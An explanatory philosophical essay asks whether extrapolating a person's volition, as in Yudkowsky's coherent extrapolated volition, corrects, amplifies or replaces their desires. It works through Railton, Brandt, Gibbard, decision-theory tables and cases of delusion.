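# Does extrapolating people's volitions make them more reflective, or only more fully what they already want?

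## What it means to extrapolate a volition, and three views of what it does

Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would choose without the errors behind their actual decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed the idea to describe what a very powerful AI should do for people, because he did not think carrying out their literal requests was good enough. People ask for things out of ignorance, haste and temper, and since long before AI, philosophers have tried to say what a person wants, or what is good for them, once those are set aside.

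*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why not: Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box, he will look back and wish he had chosen otherwise, he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have chosen B if he had known one simple fact. These reasons all support the same choice for Fred, but they need not for everyone. A person can be happy with something they would never have chosen, and can die without regretting a choice they made in ignorance.

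Fred's desire for box A is instrumental, meaning he wants it as a means to something else. His desire for the diamond is intrinsic if he wants it for its own sake and not to sell. The case is easy because Fred is mistaken only about how to get the diamond. If his belief is corrected, he will want the other box instead and still want the diamond. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. For example, Fred might wish he cared less about diamonds. Much of the disagreement about extrapolation is over which of these kinds of desire it can change.

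### Yudkowsky's formula

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI act on the wishes on which humanity's extrapolated volitions agree. He described the extrapolation, in what he called poetic terms, as a person's wish after four changes:

- "Knew more": the person has true beliefs where they now have false ones or none, as when Fred learns what is in box B.
- "Thought faster": the person has more time to think and also, by Yudkowsky's own stipulation, more intelligence. Somebody who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.
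- "Were more the people we wished we were": the extrapolation follows the person's second-order desires. If a man hates and wishes that he did not, the model of him should contain less hatred.
- "Had grown up farther together": the modelled person develops in the company of other people who are developing too, and not, as Yudkowsky puts it, alone in a padded cell.

He added that the procedure should use only the desires that the person would want it to use. The rest of the formula is about how to combine many people's wishes.

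The words "knew more" don't specify how much more. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site, the extrapolation goes much further, to people who know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. Fred is plainly still Fred after learning one extra fact, but it is less obvious who he would be if he knew everything the AI knows.

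Yudkowsky had three rough measures for this sort of trouble, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace. Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the wish looked obvious in hindsight. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Muddle is self-contradiction within the volition, as when you would not want a banana if you got one but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best possible prediction is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.

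In a second version of the example, distance and spread grow together. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer from an imaginary group of islands who has never heard of AI, and the question for his volition is what the code of a safe AI should look like. He would need years of education before he could answer, and he would have to face moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would probably write different programs, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would even recognise these people. Still, some of today's Fred's wishes apply. He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips.

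Yudkowsky recommended that ordinary people extrapolate each other's volitions only a short distance. He argued that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that decision, because humans extrapolate each other badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He thought an AI would need different precautions.

### The idea before Yudkowsky

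Philosophers use the word "idealisation" for imagining a person with better information, reasoning or self-control. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives everyday examples of why one might do this. A thirsty man stops wanting a drink when he learns that it is poisoned. Someone who wants to see a man hanged drops the wish on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The later desire looks like an improvement on the earlier one, and the information seems to be responsible.

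Henry Sidgwick and Richard Brandt both asked what a person would want if better informed. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick considered the view that a person's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed testing desires by exposing them repeatedly and vividly to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.

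In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, no lapses in means-end reasoning, and full knowledge of the laws of nature and of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition. Whatever satisfies a want that A+ would choose for A in this way is good for A. Railton means good for A's own sake, which he distinguishes from morally good. Theories on which a person's good is what an idealised version of them would want the actual person to want are called ideal advisor theories.

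Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but does not know it, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows that plenty of clear fluid would soon make Lonnie feel better, and how distasteful Lonnie would find it. Given all this, he would want to want the clear fluid if he were in Lonnie's place.

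The theory would go wrong in simple cases if it asked what A+ wants for himself instead of what he wants for A. A+ wants no more information for himself because he already has it all, but more information could still be good for A. Similarly, a Fred who knew where the diamond was would not bother to shake the boxes, but he would want the ignorant Fred to shake them before choosing. Yudkowsky's formula does not explicitly separate what the extrapolated person wants for himself from what he wants for the original.

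For Railton, clear fluid is good for Lonnie because of facts about him, such as his dehydration, his digestion, his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. The wishes of Lonnie-Plus, his idealised self, are evidence of those facts and do not create them. Railton admits that idealisation may distort this evidence, because giving a person so much knowledge could change his psychology, and A+ may be unable to put his own desires aside when he considers A's. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) is a recent criticism of the account.

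Railton was defining what it is for something to be good for a person. In 2004, Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that a machine could carry out. He denied that its output would have any moral authority, and wrote that he would have no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* later made a bolder claim. It identifies what is right, for a given speaker at a given moment, with the result of extrapolating that speaker's mind, and counts Railton's theory among its closest academic predecessors.

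### Inserting beliefs, or letting a person develop

We can extrapolate a volition in at least two ways, and they can give different results. In direct insertion, we overwrite the modelled Fred's belief that the diamond is in box A, change nothing else, and see what he chooses. In gradual development, we let the modelled Fred open the boxes, read, argue, change his habits and grow older, and see what he chooses at the end. When a correspondent asked how extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky mentioned both in a single sentence: inserting new knowledge into a mind, having the person sit and think for a year, and seeing what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up.

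Whether we overwrite Fred's beliefs or let him develop gradually hardly matters for the diamond, but it matters a great deal for larger questions. If the model keeps beliefs and desires separate, overwriting a belief cannot change his intrinsic desires, only the means by which he wants to satisfy them. Fifty years of living can change almost anything about him, including what he loves and what disgusts him. Those changes can go in many different directions, so gradual development will usually bring more spread.

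Railton relies on something like gradual development at one point. We are fairly confident about small cases, such as that Lonnie would no longer want to act on his craving if he learned what milk would do to him. A very large change of belief might be a long series of such small changes, in which case our confidence about each step could extend to A+. But this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which Railton calls a big "if". If the order does matter, two copies of Fred could learn the same facts in a different sequence and end up with different desires. Railton also observes that people who grow more alike in their beliefs tend to grow more alike in what they want, which is a reason to doubt that beliefs and desires are as separable as direct insertion requires.

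Extrapolating how a person would develop requires a rule for which changes count. Yudkowsky says the extrapolation has to start from the present self, without bringing in an outside standard of wisdom. We can ask what Fred would count as wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to that wiser Fred, tracking how far he has moved from the present one. Arbital adds that the arguments Fred meets must be of a kind he would accept as valid. This rules out a rotating pattern of pixels that changed his mind by hacking his brain, since nobody would call the result his volition.

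### Three readings

People disagree about what extrapolation does to a person in cases harder than Fred's. Suppose one man is certain that his neighbours are poisoning his water, and plans to spend his savings on getting away from them. Another man has badly beaten several people and intends to do it again.

On the corrective reading, extrapolation removes a person's errors and makes them more reflective. This reading is attractive because it allows that people can be wrong about what they value. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and does not know that it is a simple robot with no experiences. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way, and it seems fair to say that he had been making a mistake. People can also be wrong about themselves. Arbital describes someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes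 he does so out of kindness. He changes his mind when a printout of his emotions shows a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear them. Holders of this view do not treat every change of mind as an improvement, since a pill that made you think murder was right would not make it right.

They would expect the first man to lose his belief about his water, give up his plan to flee, and be glad of both changes. They would expect much the same of the second, because his violence probably rests on false beliefs about his victims, on rage that he does not endorse, or on circumstances that reward it, and he would not want to go on if he saw all this clearly. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 essay, makes this case about the president of Russia. It argues that much of what looks like evil in autocrats is what they have to do to stay in power, such as buying off cronies and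 crushing rivals. If a ruler no longer had to do this, became wiser and could learn whatever he liked, he would most likely want a world full of flourishing people. The essay allows that some minds would want others to suffer after any amount of reflection, but holds that they are rare.

On the amplifying reading, information and reasoning serve desires they did not produce, so extrapolation keeps a person's basic desires and makes them clearer, stronger or more effective. In Loeb's example, the man who wanted a hanging learns that he was looking at the defence attorney, but nothing in the story suggests that he stops wanting to see the accused hanged. The green-shoes campaigner gives up his campaign only because he already dislikes being bitter. Someone content to be bitter could read the same printout and carry on.

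Two of the best supports for this reading come from Railton, although he defends idealisation. The first is David Hume's sensible knave, who cheats whenever it benefits him. The knave understands what justice is and agrees that his own attitude is unjust, but asks why that should matter to him. He has made no mistake that more knowledge would correct. The second is a footnote in which Railton grants that, because of how some people are constituted, cruel or repulsive things may really be in their interest, and warns against wishful thinking on the subject. Yudkowsky also admits that selfish and cruel volitions might survive extrapolation. He thinks it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but calls his grounds for this worthless reasoning.

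On the amplifying reading, the man who fears his neighbours would stop fearing for his water but keep his underlying wish, which may be for safety or for revenge on people he disliked long before he suspected them of anything. If the violent man beats people to get money or respect, he may find another way once he is better informed, but if he enjoys it for its own sake, he will go on wanting it and will be better at it. A commenter on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* similarly argues that a religious zealot's wish for sinners to burn might have become part of his picture of a just world, and so could outlast his belief in God.

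On the replacement reading, extrapolation yields someone too different to speak for the original person. Someone who holds this view can accept either prediction about what the extrapolated man would want and still ask why the actual man should care. Its best-known source is the philosopher Connie Rosati, whose *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) examines the ideal of a bird's-eye view over all the lives a person might lead. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, explains one of Rosati's worries with the example of a woman who lacks empathy. To grasp how much her bluntness hurts her friends, her idealised self would have to feel for them. The actual woman does not, so her idealised self's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of them would want it. Rosati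 objects to full information in particular, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an account on which the person knows only as much as they are capable of knowing.

On the replacement reading, the man with the poisoned water would still be recognisably himself after losing one recent false belief. But if he has built twenty years of his life around that belief, the model without it may be a different person, whose wish to make peace with the neighbours would not be his. The violent man is a harder case. His extrapolated self may be gentle, but if the procedure made him gentle by adding a sympathy for others that he has never had, it found a different man's volition, which the violent man has no particular reason to follow.

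## Replacing false beliefs: what changes and what stays the same

The simplest way to make "knew more" precise comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. It divides a person into two parts. The first part, P, is their beliefs, written as a probability for each state the world might be in. The second, U, is their desires, written as a number for how much they value each outcome. If a is an act and s is a state of the world, the person picks the act with the highest expected value:

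EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summed over every state s

An act's expected value is the value of its outcome in each possible state (U), multiplied by the probability of that state (P) and added up across all the states. On this model, extrapolation replaces P with accurate beliefs, leaves U alone and repeats the calculation.

### Fred's box and the poisoner's cup

Suppose Fred is 90% sure that the diamond is in box A. He values the diamond at 100 and an empty box at 0. The diamond is really in box B.

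| Act | Value if the diamond is in A | Value if the diamond is in B | Expected value with Fred's beliefs | Expected value with accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for A | 100 | 0 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0 |
| Ask for B | 0 | 100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 100 |

Fred asks for box A based on his own beliefs, but he would ask for box B if his beliefs were accurate. Both calculations use the same desires, which are in the second and third columns.

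Correcting a belief changes a person's choice only if it changes which option has the highest expected value. Whoever does the extrapolating may also be unsure where the diamond is. If the best evidence puts the probability that it is in box B at 0.7, Fred has a 70% chance of getting it by asking for B and a 30% chance by asking for A, so his volition is still box B. If the probability for box B is only 0.4, Fred was overconfident about box A but would still ask for it after the correction.

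Fred chose sensibly given what he believed. *Practical reason*, a philosophical paper on what rationality is, describes a similar case, in which someone intends to drink a glass of liquid that is either gin or petrol. She is equally rational either way, as long as nothing in her mind registers the difference. Telling Fred where the diamond is makes him better informed, but not more reflective.

Now suppose, with the same numbers as in Fred's case, that a man wants to kill his dinner guest and has poisoned one of two cups. He is 90% sure that the poison is in the left cup, but it is in the right one. He values the guest's death at 100 and survival at 0. Given his own beliefs, handing over the left cup is worth 90 to him and the right cup 10, so he hands over the left cup and the guest lives. Given accurate beliefs, the left cup is worth 0 and the right cup 100, so he would hand over the right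 cup and the guest would die.

The corrective and amplifying readings are both true of the poisoner, since he has lost a false belief but still wants to kill and is now better at it. The readings are compatible because, in this model, the same operation corrects a person's beliefs and strengthens their pursuit of what they want. Whether we should welcome the result depends entirely on what the person originally wanted.

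Doubt can also stop someone from acting at all. Suppose the poisoner has to drink whichever cup the guest doesn't, and values his own death at −1,000. If he is 90% sure the poison is in the left cup, handing that cup over is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 to him. Handing over the right cup is worth −890. Leaving both cups on the table is worth 0, so he does that. He would need to be about 91% sure before the murder was worth the risk. Once his beliefs are accurate, handing over the right cup is worth 100, so he murders a guest he would otherwise have left alone.

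### Desires that depend on beliefs

The model assumes that we can identify a person's desires separately from their beliefs. *On the limits of idealized values* describes an imaginary paperclip-making robot, Clippy, for which this is true. Clippy's programmers wrote its goal into a part of its design that Carlsmith calls its "utility function slot". We could make Clippy vastly more knowledgeable, look in the slot, and confirm that it still wanted only paperclips. But we would not need to extrapolate Clippy to learn what it values, because we could read the slot.

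Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot. He describes human beliefs, values and habits of thought as a "jumbled, interconnected mess". Idealisation has to turn this mess into something that can serve as U. We cannot then check whether the procedure left the person's values unchanged, because there was no separate record of them to compare the result with.

This difficulty is already present in the case of Alfred and his robot puppy, Doggo. Carlsmith gives eight examples of people whose values might be mistaken, and he thinks Alfred's is basically the only straightforward mistake about means. Alfred takes Doggo to the park because he thinks this makes a conscious animal happy, but Doggo isn't conscious. The model can handle this case. Suppose Alfred values a walk at 100 if it pleases a conscious puppy and at 0 if it doesn't, and that rain lowers the value by 10. While he is 99% sure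 that Doggo is conscious, a walk in the rain is worth 89 to him. When he learns the truth, it is worth −10 and he stays at home, but his utility function U hasn't changed.

This works only because we described Alfred's desire as a desire about conscious puppies. Alfred would have said that he loved Doggo. If he loved this particular thing, he might keep taking it to the park after learning that it was a robot, much as people keep an old car running out of affection. In Carlsmith's story he stops caring, but we could not have predicted that from anything he did before the discovery. We would have to tell him, or a model of him, the truth and see what he did. We would then be using the correction to find out what his desires were, so we could hardly claim to have held them fixed while making it.

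A defender of the model can always say that a desire which disappears along with a belief was instrumental and served a deeper desire that remains. This is often plausible. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. We can say that she wanted a happy marriage and was wrong about how to get one. Sobel also imagines that he has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. Here more knowledge adds a desire, and we can say that he wanted nice things to eat all along.

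But the woman may never have wanted a happy marriage in general. She may have wanted him, and expected to be happy with him. Such deeper desires get harder to believe in as we apply the same reasoning to more of a person's life, such as their devotion to a church, their pride in a partly invented family history, or their loyalty to a friend who is secretly disloyal. If we remove every desire that depends on a questionable belief, we may be left with desires that almost everybody has, such as those for comfort, company and respect. A volition built from these would include very little that is particular to the person. The problem is worst where one false belief supports a large part of somebody's life, as some delusions do.

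Two more of Carlsmith's examples do not fit the model. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to trade holiday tickets accordingly. No scores for the three cities can match all three preferences, so Francene has no utility function U that extrapolation could leave unchanged.

Denny is about to buy a $10,000 grand piano. He knows that if he gave the money to the Against Malaria Foundation instead, he could expect to save several lives. If he imagined saving those lives more vividly, he would want to donate. Denny already believes the relevant facts, so there is nothing in P to correct. If picturing those facts changes his choice, it seems to do so by changing how much he cares.

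### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt gave vividness a central place in his theory. Cognitive psychotherapy was his way of criticising intrinsic desires using only facts and logic. Despite the name, it is not a treatment that any clinic offers. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, sets out its parts, which we can put in order as follows:

1. Pick a desire and check that it is intrinsic. It is intrinsic if it would persist while the person put all thought of its probable consequences out of mind.
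2. Collect the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, lists what these are: the propositions that the science of the person's day accepts, other factual claims that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. A fact belongs in the process only if it would have a specific effect on the person's desires.
3. Have the person bring these facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time.
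4. Keep out anything else that might influence them, including other people's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Brandt excluded these because each could bring in values from outside.
5. See which desires remain. Brandt calls a desire irrational if it cannot survive the process, and rational if it survives or if the process produces it.

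Brandt proposed replacing talk of what is good with talk of what is "rationally desired". His procedure requires only "established facts", whereas Sidgwick and Railton appeal to perfect or full information (Murphy 1999). Rosati thinks full information is a natural development of Brandt's view, because limiting the procedure to available information invites fairly obvious objections. For example, if nobody has yet discovered that a drug is harmful, no amount of vivid attention to established facts will make a person stop wanting it.

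Brandt includes the repetition because a desire can outlast the belief or experience that produced it. In the simple model, Alfred's choice changes as soon as his belief does. But Brandt's psychology relied on theories of learning by association, and someone who has learned to want or fear something by association may not stop after hearing the truth once. For example, a woman bitten by a dog in childhood may know that her neighbour's spaniel is harmless and still cross the road to avoid it. Often picturing ordinary dogs behaving in ordinary ways should weaken the aversion. Alfred too might feel tenderness for Doggo for some time after accepting that Doggo feels nothing. If we inserted the true belief into a model of him and immediately asked what he wanted, we could get a different answer from the one he would give a month later.

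Brandt described four kinds of mistaken desire. Some depend on false beliefs. Others come from parents or culture, and the person would not have formed them through experience of the thing itself. A third kind comes from generalising from untypical examples, as with the fear of dogs. The fourth is too strong because of early deprivation, as with a craving for wealth in someone who grew up poor. If Brandt is right, true beliefs do more than they did in the simple model, because they can remove desires for things as ends in themselves. (Whether reasoning can do this too is a separate dispute.) But his psychological predictions are open to doubt, since a rich woman who thinks hard about her poor childhood may become even more attached to her money.

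Brandt accepted that some desires would survive any amount of attention to the facts, because people had learned them so firmly at an early age. By his definition, these desires are rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. His examples are a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the dangers, and an alcoholic who cannot control his drinking even after losing his family, his job and his friends. Both might still have their cravings after cognitive psychotherapy. Brandt could insist that they had not really appreciated the facts, but Sennett replies that this would be speculation at best and question-begging at worst.

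One remedy Sennett considers is a third category, non-rational desires, for desires that the process does not affect. He would then call a desire rational only if the process could create or strengthen it. This distinction also helps with extrapolation. If a woman still wants to be a doctor after vividly picturing the training, the hours and the patients, her desire has passed a test that the alcoholic's craving has not, because the facts had no influence on the craving. An extrapolation that kept every surviving desire would count the craving as part of his volition, just as it would count her ambition as part of hers.

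According to Sennett, Norman Daniels objected that clearly mistaken desires need more powerful techniques. But somebody would first have to decide which desires those are, and Brandt designed his procedure to keep such judgements out. His narrower test counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation would actually diminish it. In a passage that Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt defends this test as a way to "keep some touch with reality". Piper answers that "would actually" does not make the test any less hypothetical. Hardly anyone will go through the procedure, so we still have to guess how it would turn out.

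Brandt's procedure, cognitive psychotherapy, applies to desires in general, not just cruel ones. Suppose the poisoner hates his guest because he wrongly believes that the guest ruined him. The procedure should then weaken the hatred, and perhaps the poisoner would spare the guest. But if the poisoner learned to hate people like his guest when he was very young, the hatred could survive, and Brandt would have to call it rational.

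Brandt argued that someone who had been through cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live in a society with a utilitarian moral code, one that aims at everyone's welfare. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper argues that this choice depends mainly on whether the person is benevolent independently of the therapy, not on whether they have been through it. If she is right, the amplifying reading is true even of the choice that Brandt most hoped to explain. A kind person would come out of cognitive psychotherapy wanting a kind society, but we would have no reason to expect the same of an unkind person.

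### The honest official

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), raises a different problem for Brandt. He describes an official who does not take bribes, but who would start taking them if he repeatedly and vividly pictured what they would buy. On Brandt's definition, the official's desire to be honest is irrational, because it would not survive vivid attention to the facts. Most of us would say instead that he had corrupted himself.

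Suppose the official values his honesty at 60 and the things the money would buy at 40. After some weeks of picturing a house by the sea and a boat, he values those things at 80. His probabilities haven't changed, since he always knew what the money could buy. In the simple model, only correcting a belief could strengthen the pursuit of a desire. Here one desire has grown stronger although no error has gone away, so this is amplification without correction.

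The official may have learned something. Perhaps he had only a vague idea of how pleasant it is to own a boat. We could check by asking whether he would now make different predictions, for example about how many weekends a year he would spend on it. If his predictions have improved, some of the change is a correction, but not if he would have predicted the same thing before and simply wants the boat more. Most real cases are probably a mixture.

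Denny, like the official, knows the facts and would choose differently if he pictured them more vividly. If we call the change a correction in Denny because he ends up saving lives, and a corruption in the official because he ends up taking bribes, we are judging the process by its results, using a moral standard that doesn't come from either man's beliefs.

Brandt could accept this result, as he was willing to accept other surprising implications of his definition for desires learned in childhood. He could say that "rational" is not a term of moral praise, and that a man who stays honest only while he avoids thinking about money is not very firmly honest. But Brandt also wanted "rationally desired" to replace "good". He would then have to say that taking bribes would be a good thing for the official to do, which is a stronger claim than that the official's honesty is fragile.

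He could also say that the official has gone through only half of the process. Brandt wanted people to attend to every available fact that would have a specific effect on their desires, including facts that have nothing to do with houses and boats. The official should spend just as long picturing the family who will wait another year for a permit because they cannot pay, the colleague who will find him out, and the trial. For many officials this would be enough to keep them honest. This is a good reply to a careless version of the case, but it relies on a psychological prediction that might be false of some people, and Gibbard needs only one official who has pictured all of this and still wants the boat.

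A third possibility is to limit how much vividness the process should use. Sobel's account of what information is for could help here. He gave it in reply to the philosopher David Enoch, who asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should correct them. We charge a watch's battery so that the watch will match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no such reason to charge it. Enoch suspects that people who idealise desires have an independent idea of what is good, and adjust the procedure until it gives that answer.

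Sobel replies that the information is meant to give people an accurate understanding of what their options would be like. He compares this to finding out somebody's favourite flavour of ice cream. We would have them cleanse their palate between flavours, and make sure toothpaste did not spoil the taste of the first one. We could do all this without knowing which flavour they would prefer.

Brandt could treat vividness in the same way. The official should picture the boat clearly enough to understand what it would be like to own it. Any further repetition, like the toothpaste, would affect his reaction without telling him more about the boat. Some of Sennett's criticisms of Brandt support such a limit. He points out that we don't normally need repetition or ideal vividness to take in a fact properly. He also notes that many of the therapies Brandt drew on combined facts with relaxation or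 hypnosis, so their success does not show that facts alone could have changed people's desires.

The limit is hard to set because nobody knows exactly how vivid a mental picture of a boat has to be before it counts as accurate. If we stop the official just before he would become dishonest, we have assumed that honesty is the right answer, which is what Enoch accuses people of doing. We would have to apply the same limit to Denny, who might then keep his money and buy the piano.

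Finally, Brandt could borrow from Railton and ask what the official, after picturing everything, would want his actual self to want. This is not enough by itself, because a corrupted adviser might recommend corruption. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why it is hard to rule this out. We could require the adviser to be benevolent towards his actual self, but being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

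Another of Shemmer's suggestions helps more. He imagines that his fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and wants him to convert too. Shemmer argues that it would be unreasonable for him to convert, even if he knew of this wish, and that his fully informed self therefore could not justifiably want him to. We can apply this argument to the official, since no fact about houses or boats requires an honest man to take a bribe. If it would be unreasonable for him, as he is now, to give up his honesty just because a more imaginative version of him had done so, that version could not justifiably want him to.

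This protects the official without anyone having to decide how vivid his imagination should be. But Shemmer concludes that the resulting account, although coherent, no longer matches our ordinary idea of what is good for a person. Brandt would also have to give up much of his aim of judging desires by what happens to them when a person faces the facts, because on Shemmer's account we would first need to know which changes of desire are reasonable.

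## A person with delusions

A delusion is an unfounded belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Fred was wrong about the diamond because he lacked a fact, and he would change his mind as soon as he looked in the boxes. By contrast, a man who believes that his neighbour is poisoning his water may already have had the water tested and explained away the result.

How far a result should change his mind depends on how likely he thinks it would be if his belief were true, and how likely if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

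odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the belief is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

Suppose the man is 90% sure (odds of 9 to 1) that his neighbour is poisoning him, and the laboratory finds no poison in the water.

| How the man sees a clean result | His confidence after one test | After two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times likelier if the water is safe | 31% | 2% |
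| Equally likely either way, because the neighbour could have bribed the laboratory | 90% | 90% |
| Twice as likely if the neighbour is a poisoner, because a careful poisoner would arrange it | 95% | 97% |

In the last row, every clean test makes him more certain. Real patients sometimes reason like this. *Understanding, treating, and renaming grandiose delusions* (Isham, Griffith and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with fifteen patients in England who believed, or had once believed, that they had special powers, a special identity or a special mission. One, called Mildred in the paper, had thought that God chose her to save the world from evil. Asked how she would have reacted if someone had told her it wasn't happening, she said she would have taken it as another sign that she was on the right path. Fourteen of the fifteen also had unusual experiences, such as hearing voices, which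 gave them a kind of evidence that the people arguing with them lacked.

Adding the test results to a model of the man who thinks his water is poisoned may therefore achieve nothing, or make his delusion worse. Overwriting his conclusion works better, but perhaps not for long. Suppose we lower his confidence that he is being poisoned to 0.1%, and he then drinks a glass that tastes bitter. If he considers that taste a thousand times likelier when somebody is poisoning him, his confidence rises to about 50%. To correct him permanently, we would have to change how he weighs evidence, and it isn't clear that "knew more" allows this. "Thought faster" doesn't help either, since a cleverer man could find better ways to explain away a clean test.

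Delusions sometimes respond to evidence. Max, another of the fifteen, was convinced that he belonged to the SAS, a British special forces regiment, and that the police would raid the place where he was and get him out. When nobody came, he became a bit less convinced.

### The man who wants to attack his neighbour

Suppose the man now plans to attack the neighbour. We would stop him for the neighbour's sake whatever his volition turned out to be. Extrapolation might show whether stopping him would also give him what he wants.

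If he wants to attack the neighbour only to stop the poisoning, he will lose that desire when he loses the belief, but he will still want safe water. If he wants to punish whoever has been poisoning him, he may keep that desire too, but there is no poisoner to punish. If he wants to hurt this particular neighbour, he may still want to after losing the belief, though he will have lost his excuse. We could try to find out which it is by asking what he would do if the neighbour moved to another city. He would be relieved if he wanted safety, but might go looking for the neighbour if he wanted revenge.

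The dislike may also have come first. If the two had quarrelled for years over a fence, the man may have started to suspect poison because he already hated his neighbour. Removing the belief would then leave the hatred in place, and he might soon accuse the neighbour of something else.

There is some evidence that emotion matters here as well as belief. Ullrich and colleagues reanalysed data on 1,136 psychiatric inpatients after their discharge. According to *A systematic review on the relationship between antisocial, borderline and narcissistic personality*, which summarises their study, delusions alone did not predict violence over the following ten weeks, but grandiose delusions accompanied by anger or elation were linked to serious violence. The study didn't establish whether the anger would have outlasted the delusions, which we would need to know about the man.

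Direct insertion and gradual development can give different answers for him. Immediately after we overwrite the belief, the modelled man may still be furious, just as the woman fears a spaniel she knows to be harmless, and he may still want to hit his neighbour. If we let him live for another year, his anger will probably fade and he may be horrified by what he had planned. But this assumes that we have also repaired the way he weighs evidence. If we haven't, he could rebuild the delusion from bitter-tasting water and strange looks, and the longer we let him develop, the less we should trust the result.

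### A belief that gives a life its meaning

Mark, a patient in a study by Isham and colleagues, believes he works undercover for the security services. He says it makes him feel useful to society and keeps him busy. Before, he would have been sitting in his flat, bored, watching television and drinking. All fifteen patients described their beliefs as highly meaningful, although all had also been harmed or risked harm. Some had tried to walk on water or fly, and one had gone home with a stranger she believed was God.

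If Mark lost his belief, he would no longer want to complete his assignments or keep them secret. He would presumably still want to be useful, to have something to do and to belong somewhere. Some patients also believed there would be retribution for past wrongs, and they could still want it after losing that belief.

If the only desires that survive are like these, a defender of the replacement reading could say that we have removed Mark and kept a list of human needs. But some patients keep more specific desires. Mandy believes she is a goddess who will bring peace to the world, and she also wants to help her suffering parents. She could still want to help them without believing she is a goddess, and might find more effective ways to do it.

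Direct insertion would give us a model of Mark who is back in his flat and knows that he has never been an agent. He might well want the belief back. Max recalled slipping into "quite a deep depression" when he realised the truth, because he had gone from being really important to really unimportant. A fully informed Mark could decide that the actual Mark was better off not knowing, and we could not dismiss this as part of the delusion, because he would have no false beliefs.

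Gradual development could turn out differently. Bob, who once thought he could become the next Messiah, said that good therapy would make a person want to be in reality. He suggested exercise, projects, new skills, attention to the person's love life and a sense of having some worth in society. The modelled Mark might be glad to learn the truth if he had all this first, but if he learned the truth beforehand, he might be too miserable to do any of it. The two models would end up with the same facts but different wishes, a possibility that worried Railton when he imagined adding information in small steps.

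Isham and colleagues similarly warn that trying to change such a belief in treatment, without first making up for what it gives the person, is likely to be difficult and could do harm. Where the only harm comes from other people's reactions, they think it might be better to help the patient decide whom to tell. But we can't tell from their study how often people miss their delusions, because they chose the fifteen patients for variety and only five had entirely given up the belief they discussed.

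### Refusing to consider being wrong

Yudkowsky also describes a stubborn version of Fred. This Fred insists that the diamond is in box A, refuses to consider that it could be in box B, and won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong. Yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is muddled because it contradicts itself. Fred wants people to accept that the diamond is in box A, and he also wants the diamond.

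If Fred would shrug at the empty box and say that at least he had made his own choice, there would be no contradiction, and we could give him box A without guilt. So whether there is a muddle depends on how he would react to finding the box empty. That test is harder to apply to a delusion. Fred would learn the truth by opening the box, but the man who fears his neighbour could attack the neighbour, search his house, find no poison and conclude that it was well hidden. He would react with horror only if we had already repaired his reasoning.

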